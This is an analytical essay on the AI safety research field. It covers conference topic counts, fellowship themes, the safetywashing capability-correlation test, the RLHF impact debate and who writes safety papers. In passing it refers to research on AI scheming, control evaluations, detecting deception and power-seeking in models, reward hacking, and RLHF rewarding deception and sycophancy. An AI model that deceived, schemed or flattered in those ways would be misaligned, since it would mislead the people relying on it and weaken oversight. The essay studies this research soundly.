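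These areas are kinds of harm, whereas most of the topics in Silva and Oduro's list are kinds of technique. An interpretability paper that explains why a model invents facts would count under information hazards here and under interpretability in their list. A ranking of harms and a ranking of techniques can both be correct for the same papers, so it is hard to say that the field studies one thing more than another.

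### What safety programmes train people to study

We can look at fellowships to see what the safety community wants people to work on, rather than which papers conference reviewers accepted. In these programmes, newcomers carry out a research project under an experienced mentor. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2026) collects the projects and mentors that four of them advertise (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labels each with its research themes. Garg had been applying for such positions and came to see every project as a senior researcher's bet about what will matter.

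The programmes' lists include many topics that conferences rarely publish. The mentor topics for Pivotal's fellowship, listed in *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, include scheming, control evaluations, tests of what AI can do in biology, mechanistic interpretability, cooperation between AI systems and the geopolitics of superintelligence. One of the 137 projects SPAR listed for spring 2026 was about screening orders for synthetic DNA, which is meant to stop people from buying the ingredients of a dangerous pathogen. Silva and Oduro's ten conferences published one paper on biological risk in six years.

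Conferences aren't necessarily rejecting the work. A fellowship project may end in a blog post, a policy brief or nothing at all, and its topic shows only what the mentor hoped to study. Most of Pivotal's recent fellows have gone on to funded extensions of up to six months, and peer review takes several months more, so a project that began in spring 2026 might not reach a conference until 2027. If fellowship topics are a good predictor of later papers, the catastrophic topics should make up a larger share of conference papers over the next year or two. The Tracker's higher figure might be an early sign of this, but the Tracker uses a different list of topics, so it's hard to tell.

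Fellowships also give each project more labels. One SPAR project, led by Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun at Berkeley, aims to detect signs of deception and power-seeking inside a model and stop the model before it acts. SPAR tags the project as alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. In Silva and Oduro's table it would have only one main topic, quite possibly interpretability, in which case the number of control papers would stay at two. Comparing fellowship themes with conference topics therefore exaggerates the gap unless both allow the same number of labels.

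### Do the conferences neglect catastrophic risks?

Silva and Oduro, who are critics of the safety field, argue that the catastrophic risks it uses to make its case to the public are "almost absent from its peer-reviewed output". They find this surprising because the usual complaint is that safety researchers think about nothing else. People who worry about catastrophe also have reason to be unhappy, because if loss of control is the main danger, 14 papers on scheming and two on control seem too few out of 2,182 in six years.

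The count of 28 papers is rather strict. Scalable oversight is largely about supervising systems that know more than their supervisors, which is close to the centre of the worry about losing control. Research on monitoring, model organisms and agent foundations has similar aims. Adding these four topics brings the total to 199, or 9% of the safety papers, and the same sum for the Tracker gives 350, or 15%. I think this is a fairer estimate of research aimed at the distinctive problems of very capable AI, although some oversight papers will have been written for more ordinary reasons. Even by this count, most safety research is on other topics.

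Defenders of the current mix of topics can say that general tools serve many purposes. If interpretability researchers learned to recognise deception inside a model, the method could help with scheming, fraud and other problems, so the work could be relevant to catastrophe even if the abstract never mentioned one. The argument is reasonable, but topic counts can't test it. To test it, we would need to know whether the people who evaluate models for dangerous behaviour use the tools, or at least whether their papers cite the interpretability papers.

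Some evidence suggests that the benefits don't arrive automatically. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Smith and colleagues explain that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, which means working out a model's internal mechanisms in full. The team now tries to solve particular problems that it considers critical to making artificial general intelligence go well, and checks its progress by experiment. It would have had less reason to change its approach if it had expected general understanding to solve those problems eventually. This is only one team, and its new approach still relies on interpretability, but the change suggests that defenders should distinguish research aimed at a specific danger from research that might be useful one day. Silva and Oduro's interpretability category includes both kinds.

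Another defence is that these tables give each paper only one main topic, so a paper about detecting scheming with interpretability tools is counted only under interpretability. Silva and Oduro's model could also record a secondary topic for each paper, and they plan to release the labels, so anyone will be able to count the papers with a catastrophic topic in second place. If one in twenty of the remaining papers had one, that would add 108 papers and raise the total from 1.3% to about 6%. I guess the true figure is close to that. It would have to be far higher for catastrophic risk to be a major theme of the conference papers.

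Researchers may also publish this work elsewhere, as they do with much alignment theory. Company documents partly support this. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the technical reports and model cards for seven families of models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and found that cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats had received more attention over the last two years. They counted any discussion of a danger, so their results don't show how good the testing was. Testing a model for these abilities often requires access before release, and some results in biology are too sensitive to publish in full, so companies plausibly do much of this work outside the conferences. This explanation fits scheming and control less well, because outsiders can study them with models that anyone can download.

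### Do safety papers neglect harm to people?

The other complaint is that safety researchers write about models and overlook the people who use them. Silva and Oduro found that 246 of the 2,182 safety abstracts (11.3%) mention harm to people or social groups in at least one sentence, compared with 77.8% of ethics abstracts. The share barely changed as the field grew much larger, from 10.6% in 2020–2022 to 11.3% in 2023–2025.

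The measure of harm to people is narrower than it sounds, because it excludes mentions of catastrophic risk and general references to "harmful content". An abstract that warned that AI could help start a pandemic, but said no more about the victims, would be counted as mentioning no harm to people. A safety field devoted entirely to preventing human extinction could therefore score zero. For the same reason, more papers on biological weapons would answer the first complaint but not the second.

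Only 2% of interpretability abstracts mention harm to people, which lowers the average. The share is 17% for alignment training, 22% for red-teaming, 26% for tests for harmful or untrustworthy outputs, and 46% for audits. Leaving out interpretability raises the overall share only to about 16%, so the "general tools" defence, which works best for interpretability, explains only part of the low figure. Researchers who test chatbots for harmful replies usually don't say in the abstract who would be harmed.

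The definitions explain more. Silva and Oduro normally class a paper on discrimination as ethics, so their safety count leaves out the papers most likely to mention harm to people. In the two fields combined, 3,532 of the 6,408 papers (55%) mention it. The conferences publish this research as ethics, which is a problem only if one thinks the division of labour between the two fields doesn't work.

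Silva and Oduro think it doesn't, and race is their main example. Only eight safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. They admit that this is partly a result of their own definitions, so they also looked at the language of all 254 papers that focus on race, whatever their class. Only three describe the racial harm in safety terms. In some of the others, researchers found that safety measures (methods for removing toxic language, hate speech filters and even alignment training) could harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English, but they presented these findings as ethics. I find this the most persuasive part of the argument. People who build safety filters need to know if the filters block users because of their dialect, and they may not find out if the research is labelled as ethics.

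Safety researchers' methods make such problems hard to spot. Almost all safety papers (94%) rely on automated metrics, and 38% analyse a model's internals. About 1% study people, 0.8% draw on systems in use, and 0.4% (roughly nine papers) include an audit. Ethics researchers also rely heavily on automated metrics, but they study people about ten times as often.

Chalkidis and Søgaard similarly complain that neither field has studied deskilling or addiction much. Deskilling is losing an ability by leaving the work to AI, and addiction here means using chatbots compulsively despite the damage it does. Among about 18,000 conference papers in 2025, they found 10 on any kind of threat to cognition and mental health. Two papers dealt with addiction and none with deskilling. Companies' documents also gave these threats little attention.

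There is some early evidence that the harms exist. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a study by Budzyń and colleagues in which doctors used to AI assistance during colonoscopies became markedly worse at the procedure. In another study, Shen and Tamkin followed 52 novice software engineers and found that those with AI help understood the code less well. The evidence on addiction is weaker. Fang and colleagues monitored nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks and found that heavier users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

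Chalkidis and Søgaard offer several explanations for the neglect, though they say these largely reflect their own perception. Companies have to obey laws on discrimination and illegal content, for instance, and have no commercial reason to get people to use their products less. They think academics follow the companies' lead because the companies have the money and computing power. They also point out that some harms are easier to identify than others, which seems to me the most convincing explanation for conference papers. A researcher can collect a thousand toxic replies and measure in an afternoon whether a new method reduces them, whereas finding out whether a doctor's skills have declined takes months and requires doctors who agree to take part.

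Research on deskilling also belongs to medicine, education and psychology, so its absence from NeurIPS doesn't mean that nobody is doing it. A keyword search will also miss some relevant work. Chalkidis and Søgaard list sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users, among the causes of addiction. A paper on making models less sycophantic could therefore help with addiction without using the word, much as an interpretability paper could help with scheming. Counting such papers would raise the total, though probably not for deskilling, because that harm comes from relying on the AI even when its answers are good.

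## Whether ordinary machine learning research makes AI safer

A safety label describes a paper's topic or stated purpose, but the research may have quite different effects. Making training cheaper helps both hospitals and criminals. A safety researcher who makes a chatbot more obedient may also make it easier to sell. Judging whether machine learning research as a whole makes AI safer therefore requires an account of how people use the results. Researchers have tried to provide one by argument and, more recently, by measurement.

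### Two maps of the ordinary fields

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, drew up a research agenda for academics. They defined safety research as machine learning research "aimed at making the adoption of ML more beneficial", with an emphasis on long-term dangers and rare, extreme events. They named four problems, and most of the work they put under them already had a field of its own:

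| Problem | Aim | Existing research that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Models that withstand attackers and unusual events | Distribution shift, adversarial examples |
| Monitoring | Spotting misuse, errors and hidden functions | Anomaly detection, calibration, backdoor detection |
| Alignment | Models that pursue human values that are hard to specify | Learning values from people, controllable text generation |
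| Systemic safety | Reducing dangers in the surroundings of AI systems | Machine learning for cybersecurity, forecasting |

Some of the links are less obvious than the table suggests. For example, people who study attacks on image classifiers may be working on reward hacking without knowing it. Suppose a company trains one network to score answers and a second to write answers that score highly. If the first network overrates some kind of bad answer, the second will tend to find it and produce more of it. This is in effect an attack on the first network, much like doctoring an image to fool a classifier.

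Hendrycks and colleagues had reservations about some of the work in these fields. They noted that most research on adversarial robustness assumed an attacker could make only tiny changes to an input. A criminal trying to get malware past a detector has no reason to keep the changes small. A field can therefore be relevant to safety even if many of its papers contribute little.

The agenda's stated purpose depended partly on its audience. In a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks and a co-author explained that the 2021 paper was written for academics, many of whom would not have welcomed a full discussion of existential risk. The post presents many of the same research areas as ways to prevent an existential catastrophe.

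Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, was more selective. Critch rated ten fields for their bearing on risks as bad as human extinction, using three criteria. Helpfulness is what a contribution would do for existential safety, given how people are likely to use it. Educational value is how much a researcher worried about extinction would learn from the field. Neglect is how far technical progress falls short of what is needed. Here are six of the fields, with scores out of ten:

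| Field | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 |

Critch calls the scores "entirely subjective", so the reasons matter more than the numbers. Interpretability scores well because developers who understand a system are less likely to misjudge it, and because rival companies or countries could more easily reach agreements about systems they can inspect.

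The case for fairness research is less direct. Critch thinks governments find it hard to demand something of AI companies if the companies can say it is technically impossible. Suppose a legislature wants banks to show that their lending software treats applicants fairly. If researchers have already published a workable method, the banks can't plausibly refuse on technical grounds. Each demand that companies meet makes AI easier to govern, which should help when governments require companies to avoid a catastrophe. On this view, fairness researchers have been reducing the risk of extinction even if they have no interest in it.

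Several steps in that argument are weak, and Critch offers little evidence that rules on fair lending lead to rules on catastrophic risks. Daniel Filan objected in the comments that regulation often protects established companies or serves unjust ends, so research that makes regulation easier isn't automatically good. Filan still thought that letting more people hold AI companies to account would probably reduce existential risk.

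### The dispute over robustness

Hendrycks and colleagues put robustness first on their agenda, but Critch gives it one out of ten. They disagree partly about incentives. Critch argues that companies need reliable products and will pay for this research anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that companies have reason to prevent common failures but much less reason to prepare for events nobody has yet seen. Both could be right if most robustness research deals with common failures.

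Critch also argues that better robustness mainly lets companies release AI sooner. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, questioned this in the comments, saying Critch seemed to assume that a company releases a system once its reliability reaches a fixed level. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together, such as reliability and speed.

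Suppose a system scores 4 for reliability and 4 for speed, and gains a point on each every year. Researchers then find a method that immediately adds two points of reliability. The company launches the system when reliability reaches 6 under Critch's rule, or when the two scores add up to 12 under Christiano's.

| Launch rule | New method? | Years until launch | Reliability at launch | Speed at launch |
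|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability alone | No | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Reliability alone | Yes | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Reliability plus speed | No | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Reliability plus speed | Yes | 1 | 7 | 5 |

If only reliability counts, the public gets an equally reliable system two years earlier. If both qualities count, the system is more reliable and still arrives a year earlier. Critch replied that reliability dominates real decisions so strongly that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. Neither cited data, but comparing how reliable products were at launch before and after an advance in robustness could begin to answer the question.

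### The capability-correlation test

Ren, Basart and colleagues distrust arguments of this kind in *Safetywashing* (2024). For most of the safety topics they cover, they list plausible reasons to work on the topic and equally plausible reasons not to, and conclude that researchers can't use such reasoning to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. Hendrycks, also a co-author of this paper, wrote those lists.

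Their alternative is a test of benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks on which researchers score models. If scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever models become more capable, a company can present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. The test has five steps:

1. Score many models on several capability benchmarks, and arrange the results in a table $B$ with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
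2. Rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores don't dominate.
3. Find the first principal component, $PC_1$, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. Model $i$'s capabilities score is $(B \cdot PC_1)_i$.
4. Score the same models on a safety benchmark, arranged so that higher means safer.
5. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores. It compares only the order of the models, and runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order).

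Take five invented models and two capability benchmarks, one on maths and one on general knowledge:

| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | −2.06 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 35 | 55 | −0.50 | 42 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 50 | −0.35 | 38 | 85 |
| D | 65 | 60 | 0.85 | 55 | 55 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 2.06 | 61 | 60 |

With two benchmarks that rise together, the first component weights them equally, so the capabilities score is the sum of the rescaled results divided by √2. Model A is 1.41 standard deviations below average in maths and 1.50 below in knowledge, which gives −2.06. If $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models, the Spearman correlation is

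$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

On truthfulness, the order is the same as on capability, except that B and C are swapped. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. On jailbreaks they add up to 22, so the correlation is −0.1. A company that simply trained a bigger model could expect a better truthfulness score but not better resistance to jailbreaks.

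Ren and colleagues used 12 capability benchmarks and 26 chat models. The capabilities score captured about 71% of the variation in the benchmark results. These are some of the correlations they found:

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising what is ethical | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving replies that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
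| Answering graduate-level science questions | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Treating groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Stating confidence accurately | Calibration error | 0.20 |
| Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Behaving ethically in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

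For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability by this standard. Ren and colleagues suggest that benchmarks of ethical knowledge may correlate with capability while benchmarks of behaviour do not, since a model can identify the right action and still take another. They warn against relying even on that distinction without measuring the correlation.

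How closely a safety measure correlates with capability can depend on the formula as much as on the topic. Suppose one model answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always states 60% confidence, while another answers 90% correctly and always states 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure for which lower is better, averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome. It is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, so the second looks better calibrated only because it answers more questions correctly. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between capability and calibration when they used the Brier score, but only 0.20 when they measured calibration error alone.

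The test also gives different results for different parts of the 2021 agenda. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that are difficult for classifiers, scores had a 0.98 correlation with ordinary accuracy. For images deliberately altered to fool the classifier, the correlation was −0.42. Both are robustness problems, but only the second looks like one that improving ordinary accuracy won't solve.

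### How to read a high correlation

A problem can be important even if performance on it correlates highly with capability. Suppose five models, from least to most capable, avoid a dangerous mistake 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14% of the time. The correlation is 1, but the best model still makes the mistake 86% of the time. Even if a property improves with capability, it may improve too slowly, so that companies release dangerous systems before it is good enough.

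The correlation weakens the claim that research on the problem adds anything. Suppose a company's old model scores 60 on a truthfulness benchmark, and its new, larger model scores 71 after training with a truthfulness method. If the larger model would have scored 70 without the method, the method accounts for only one of the eleven points gained. Training the larger model both with and without the method would show how much the method contributed.

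Many researchers already make that comparison, and a method that passes it has improved something even if the benchmark correlates strongly with capability. Ren and colleagues don't want to rely on the practice because they think such norms fade. For example, early work on corrupted images proposed measures that corrected for a model's general ability, but later papers moved away from them. Ren and colleagues also describe pressures that affect which work gets labeled as safety. A famous safety researcher's paper tends to count as safety by default, companies want good publicity, and applicants describe their work in whatever terms funders like.

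The high correlations may also arise because the companies with the most capable models put the most effort into safety training. Safety researchers' work, rather than capability, would then explain the better safety scores. Base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots, allow a partial check. The correlation between capability and TruthfulQA scores was 0.70 in base models and 0.81 in chat models, so safety training can't account for most of that link.

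Ren and colleagues' conclusion about scalable oversight is less convincing. They call GPQA a capability benchmark because scores on it correlate with model capability. But an oversight researcher might use its questions to test whether a non-expert can get true answers from a model with more expertise. The result would be the person's accuracy, which Ren and colleagues did not measure. They are right that many papers on oversight report only how well the AI answers.

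Low correlations also need careful interpretation, because a benchmark that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero and wouldn't be worth working on. Negative correlations are perhaps the most useful for choosing research topics, because they indicate problems that get worse as models improve. The correlation for biological weapons is negative almost by definition, since the benchmark is a knowledge test with the score reversed. It still illustrates why greater capability may not make AI safer overall, as the same advance can reduce false answers and increase dangerous knowledge.

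### Later tests of the result

Ren and colleagues had a small sample. Even if all 26 models were unrelated, a Spearman correlation would have to be at least about 0.39 in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance. The correlations for ethics questions and truthfulness are far beyond that threshold, but the −0.31 for jailbreaks doesn't reach it. Many of the models came from the same families, so the true uncertainty is larger.

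In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for their main analysis. Their results partly repeat the earlier ones. Benchmarks on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks on the same safety topic, though the correlation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The main exceptions were tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and tests of whether they avoid refusing harmless ones. Models that did well on one of these kinds of test tended to do badly on the other.

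One of their examples is BBQ, often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new models. In a typical question, Maria and John go to the gym, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Ren and colleagues had already criticised Google DeepMind for presenting part of BBQ as a safety measure.

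Desai and colleagues also found that, among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject. Benchmarks on which a language model grades free-form answers formed their own group. This complicates the test, because some of the gap between, say, TruthfulQA and jailbreak tests could come from comparing multiple-choice questions with open conversation. Format can't explain everything, because a language model also grades MT-Bench, which tracks capability closely.

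*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that, for AI agents, how closely safety scores tracked general capability depended on the metric. R-Judge asks a model to read records of what an agent did and decide whether they are unsafe. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with a general knowledge benchmark. The share of safe records that a model called safe correlated at only 0.16. R-Judge's usual headline score was worse than both measures in one respect, because a program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the 21 models.

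Their warning about small samples applies to this whole line of research. The 0.16 figure was 0.85 when they had tested only nine models. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, disappeared when they had tested 18.

*PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined models are to behave dangerously when acting as agents, for instance in cybersecurity. Safety on this measure had a correlation of only about 0.10 with general capability, which fits the suggestion that knowledge tracks capability but behaviour doesn't. However, the paper measured capability by a leaderboard based on which chatbot replies people prefer. Ren and colleagues treated the same leaderboard as an *alignment* benchmark and found a correlation of 0.62 with capability. Safety and capability are probably hard to separate if researchers disagree about which of them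 a benchmark measures.

### Human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known example of overlap between safety research and ordinary machine learning research. People compare a language model's answers and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano worked on the technique at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a step towards supervising more powerful systems. OpenAI later used it to help build ChatGPT.

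Two years before ChatGPT came out, Critch gave preference learning one out of ten for helpfulness, arguing that companies would mostly use it to make products people want. Critch judged alignment research in general similarly, expecting it to bring powerful systems into use sooner and leave less time to negotiate treaties. Critch was right about the products, but it is harder to say whether they made the world less safe.

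In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends that research. He argues, roughly, that researchers can't make much progress on difficult alignment problems until they have tried the basic solution and seen where it fails. He adds that more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same technical parts, and that safety researchers who refuse to work on anything useful would never learn how to make their ideas work in practice.

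Christiano thinks RLHF sped up AI only slightly, because few people worked on it, other methods could do much of the same job, and somebody would have developed it anyway. He makes what he calls a wild guess that this work and early language-model training at OpenAI shortened the time to powerful AI by a few days. Holding the technique back might also have caused problems later, because people would have underestimated language models for longer and then invested in a greater rush once they noticed what the models could do.

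A critic commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that RLHF was nearly the only important difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. The critic said ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and estimated that this added about $10 billion of investment in capabilities. Christiano instead attributed ChatGPT's impact to its free and convenient chat interface and to improvements in the underlying model that the public hadn't noticed.

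The commenters looked for evidence in two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on good examples and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano thought the difference in quality was modest, while another commenter had found the older model unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT much better. The newer model may also have had different training data, so RLHF may not explain all of the difference. The critic also cited Sydney, Microsoft's hostile early chatbot, as an example of what a company gets without RLHF, but this relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

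The two sides were closer on the size of the effect than they first seemed. The critic put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of it. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of that size, and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought each dollar of the $10 billion sped up dangerous AI three to five times as much as an average dollar of AI investment, and saw some chance that ChatGPT had made competition between companies much worse.

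Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF did little harm or good if somebody else would have developed it anyway, and did real harm if nobody would have. Christiano answered that doing something earlier, or in a different way, matters even when it is bound to happen. That's fair, but it applies to the harm as well as the good. If RLHF arrived a year early, the safety benefit is what researchers learned from it in that year, and the harm is that companies had an extra year to use it.

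In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano concedes that most of the follow-up work didn't succeed very well with GPT-3, so having RLHF early was worth less than it might have been. This weakens the defence of RLHF research more than the argument over billions of dollars does, because the defence rests on what RLHF made possible afterwards.

Other critics say that RLHF creates its own dangers. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* includes the complaint that RLHF trains a model to say whatever wins approval, even if that means deceiving the person giving it. The compendium also lists sycophancy among the problems of larger models trained this way. *Safetywashing* suggests that RLHF isn't the only cause, since sycophancy got worse with capability to nearly the same degree in base models (−0.66) as in chat models (−0.67).

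The capability-correlation test can't settle the case of RLHF. Benchmarks of human preference correlate strongly with capability, so a better score is weak evidence of safety. But Christiano never based his defense of RLHF on benchmark scores, and no benchmark of current models measures how much RLHF helped later research. He also agrees with the critics that work on RLHF doesn't automatically count as alignment progress, and that researchers should be able to name the failure they are trying to fix.

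### Whether the overall effect is good, small or bad

One position is that much mainstream research makes AI safer. Its supporters can point to anomaly detection, calibration and defences against attack. Researchers developed these largely for ordinary reasons, but a careful operator of a powerful system would want them. In this view, there is far more useful work than the small share of papers with a safety label suggests. The weakness of this position is that nearly any result could help somebody make something safer, so it is easy to claim that research is useful in principle.

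Others think that most of the research has little effect on serious risks. A better fracture detector, for example, helps patients but hardly affects whether people keep control of AI. Where companies already want a result, an academic who publishes it may only bring it forward by a few months. Little effect seems the most natural assumption about a typical paper, but small effects can add up. The ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied accepted nearly 15 other papers for every safety paper in 2025. If the average other paper raised risk by a fifteenth as much as the average safety paper lowered it, the effects would roughly cancel out.

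On the most pessimistic view, much ordinary machine learning research increases risk by making AI more capable before anyone knows how to control it. The same concern applies to some safety research, as Critch argued about alignment. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes judging work by the balance between safety and capabilities. By that standard, a method that improves safety slightly without improving capabilities could be better than one that greatly improves both.

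The pessimists need to show that published research speeds up AI progress. Among the base models that Ren and colleagues tested, the computing power used in training had a 0.97 correlation with capability. This doesn't show that ideas hardly matter, because those models all relied on much the same published methods, and comparing them can't reveal what the methods contributed.

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the three positions:

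- Researchers could draw a random sample of main-track papers from five years ago and trace where people used the results, whether in safeguards, in training more capable models or nowhere. Frequent use in safeguards would favour the optimists.
- They could add a method to a fixed model and report the change in both safety and capability. Repeated over many methods, this would show how often the two come together.
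- Companies could publish how often their systems failed at launch. If advances in reliability led only to earlier launches, as Critch expects, the failure rates would stay about the same.
- Historians of the field could look at how often separate groups made the same discovery and how far apart. Short gaps would mean that a single paper changes little in either direction.

Companies hold much of this evidence, particularly on which papers their engineers used and what determined launch dates. Even complete records would not fully resolve the disagreement, because people also differ over how much harm a few weeks of faster progress does. Someone who, like Christiano, expects the most useful safety research to happen only once systems are close to dangerous will mind an early speed-up less than someone who wants that time to negotiate treaties.

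## Who writes safety papers, and with whom

Let $S$ be the set of people who have written at least one safety paper, and $G$ the set of people who have written at least one machine learning paper about something else. Some people belong to both sets, and their number can be given as a fraction of either one:

$$o_S = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|} \qquad\qquad o_G = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}$$

Suppose 100,000 people published machine learning papers over some period, 1,500 of them wrote about safety, and 1,200 of those also wrote about something else. Then $o_S$ is 1,200 out of 1,500, or 80%, and $o_G$ is 1,200 out of the 99,700 who wrote about something other than safety, or 1.2%.

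The two fractions are related by $o_G = o_S \times |S|/|G|$. In the example, $o_G$ would be only about 1.5% even if every safety author also did other research, so $o_S$ is the better measure of whether safety researchers are a separate group.

Even 80% needs something to compare it with. If chance alone decided what each paper was about, and 6% of papers were about safety, then among people with two papers, at least one of them on safety, the share who had also written about something else would be

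$$\frac{2 \times 0.06 \times 0.94}{1 - 0.94^2} \approx 97\%$$

Against that benchmark, 80% would be a sign of specialisation. But among people with only one paper, the overlap is zero by definition, so a fair study would have to compare authors with about the same number of papers.

Nobody appears to have measured either fraction for safety and machine learning, although it looks feasible. Both the Tracker and Roytburg and Miller's study began with every paper at their conferences, so somebody could count how many people who wrote the safety papers also wrote any of the others. The main difficulty is that different people share names. If a safety researcher and a vision researcher are both called Wei Wang, a careless count would treat them as one person who works on both subjects. For now, the evidence is indirect and consists of who employs and funds the authors, how often they return to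 the subject, and whom they write with.

### Ties to safety organisations

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, by the Tracker's creators, also examines who was behind the safety papers. They searched each paper's first page and acknowledgments for names from a list they had made of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They then used a language model to classify each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgment or a passing mention. Of the roughly 2,300 papers whose full text they could retrieve, about 600 (26%) had a tie to something on the list.

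That share has fallen a long way:

| Year | Safety papers checked | With a tie | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| 2020–2025 | about 1,320 | about 445 | about 34% |
| 2026 (no NeurIPS) | 954 | 150 | 16% |

The middle row is the total minus the other two rows. The creators call the share "slightly shrinking", which seems to understate the decline. They also say that the listed organisations publish more every year. If so, fewer than 150 papers had a tie in each of 2024 and 2025, which is at most 40% of the safety papers in 2024 and 20% in 2025. For the number of papers with a tie to reach 445, around 70% of the safety papers from 2020 to 2023 would need to have had one. That figure is sensitive to rounding (it drops to just under half if "about 600" was really 550), but it suggests that papers with a tie made up a large part of the safety papers until the field grew rapidly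 in 2024.

Papers with no tie to the listed organisations rose from 4 in 2019 to 804 in 2026 and account for about 85% of the growth in safety papers over that period.

The creators estimate that they missed around 10% of ties, such as when authors thanked a mentor deep in an appendix. Correcting for this raises the 2026 figure from 150 to about 167. They also couldn't retrieve 45 ICML 2026 papers whose titles had changed. Even if all of them had ties, the share would be only 21%.

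A bigger problem is that the list of safety organisations includes the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Google DeepMind has at least one author on 107 of the 600 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, so together they could account for as many as 232. The list also includes Mila, a large machine learning institute in Montreal where many people work on subjects other than safety. The share of papers with a tie to a dedicated safety organisation must therefore be well below 26%.

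The order changes if only the organisation that led each paper is counted. MATS, the fellowship programme, then comes first with 48 papers, followed by Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. This ranking depends on the rules for assigning credit. A company is credited with a paper only if its own authors led the work, while MATS is credited even if the authors only thank it. The creators say they were also lenient with non-commercial institutions, so Mila is credited with some papers that its members only co-wrote or mentored.

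Funding is much more concentrated. Authors credit Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, in 120 papers. The next most credited philanthropic funders are the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8. Only about one safety paper in twenty credits Open Philanthropy, though its influence on the subject may still be considerable. Most authors presumably live on university or company salaries and ordinary research grants.

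Silva and Oduro, drawing on Ahmed's work, describe AI safety as an insular community with overlapping funding networks. This does not describe recent conference authors well, because about five in six of their 2026 papers had no visible connection to that community's institutions.

Someone without a tie isn't necessarily an ordinary machine learning researcher. A doctoral student who reads LessWrong every day and works only on deceptive AI has no tie if a university pays the stipend. The definition also gives a tie to a DeepMind engineer who spends just one month a year on safety. The Tracker concludes that the field should now put more effort into improving existing authors' research and less into adding people. That makes sense if outsiders' papers tend to be less useful against serious risks, but the Tracker doesn't measure whether they are.

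### The largest producers under a broad definition

ETO's figures, which use a broad definition and cover all English-language research from 2019 to 2024, have a completely different set of names at the top. These are ETO's ten largest producers of safety articles:

| Organisation | Safety articles | Citations per article | Articles among the most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | 646 | 90 | 126 |
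| Tsinghua University | 588 | 57 | 145 |
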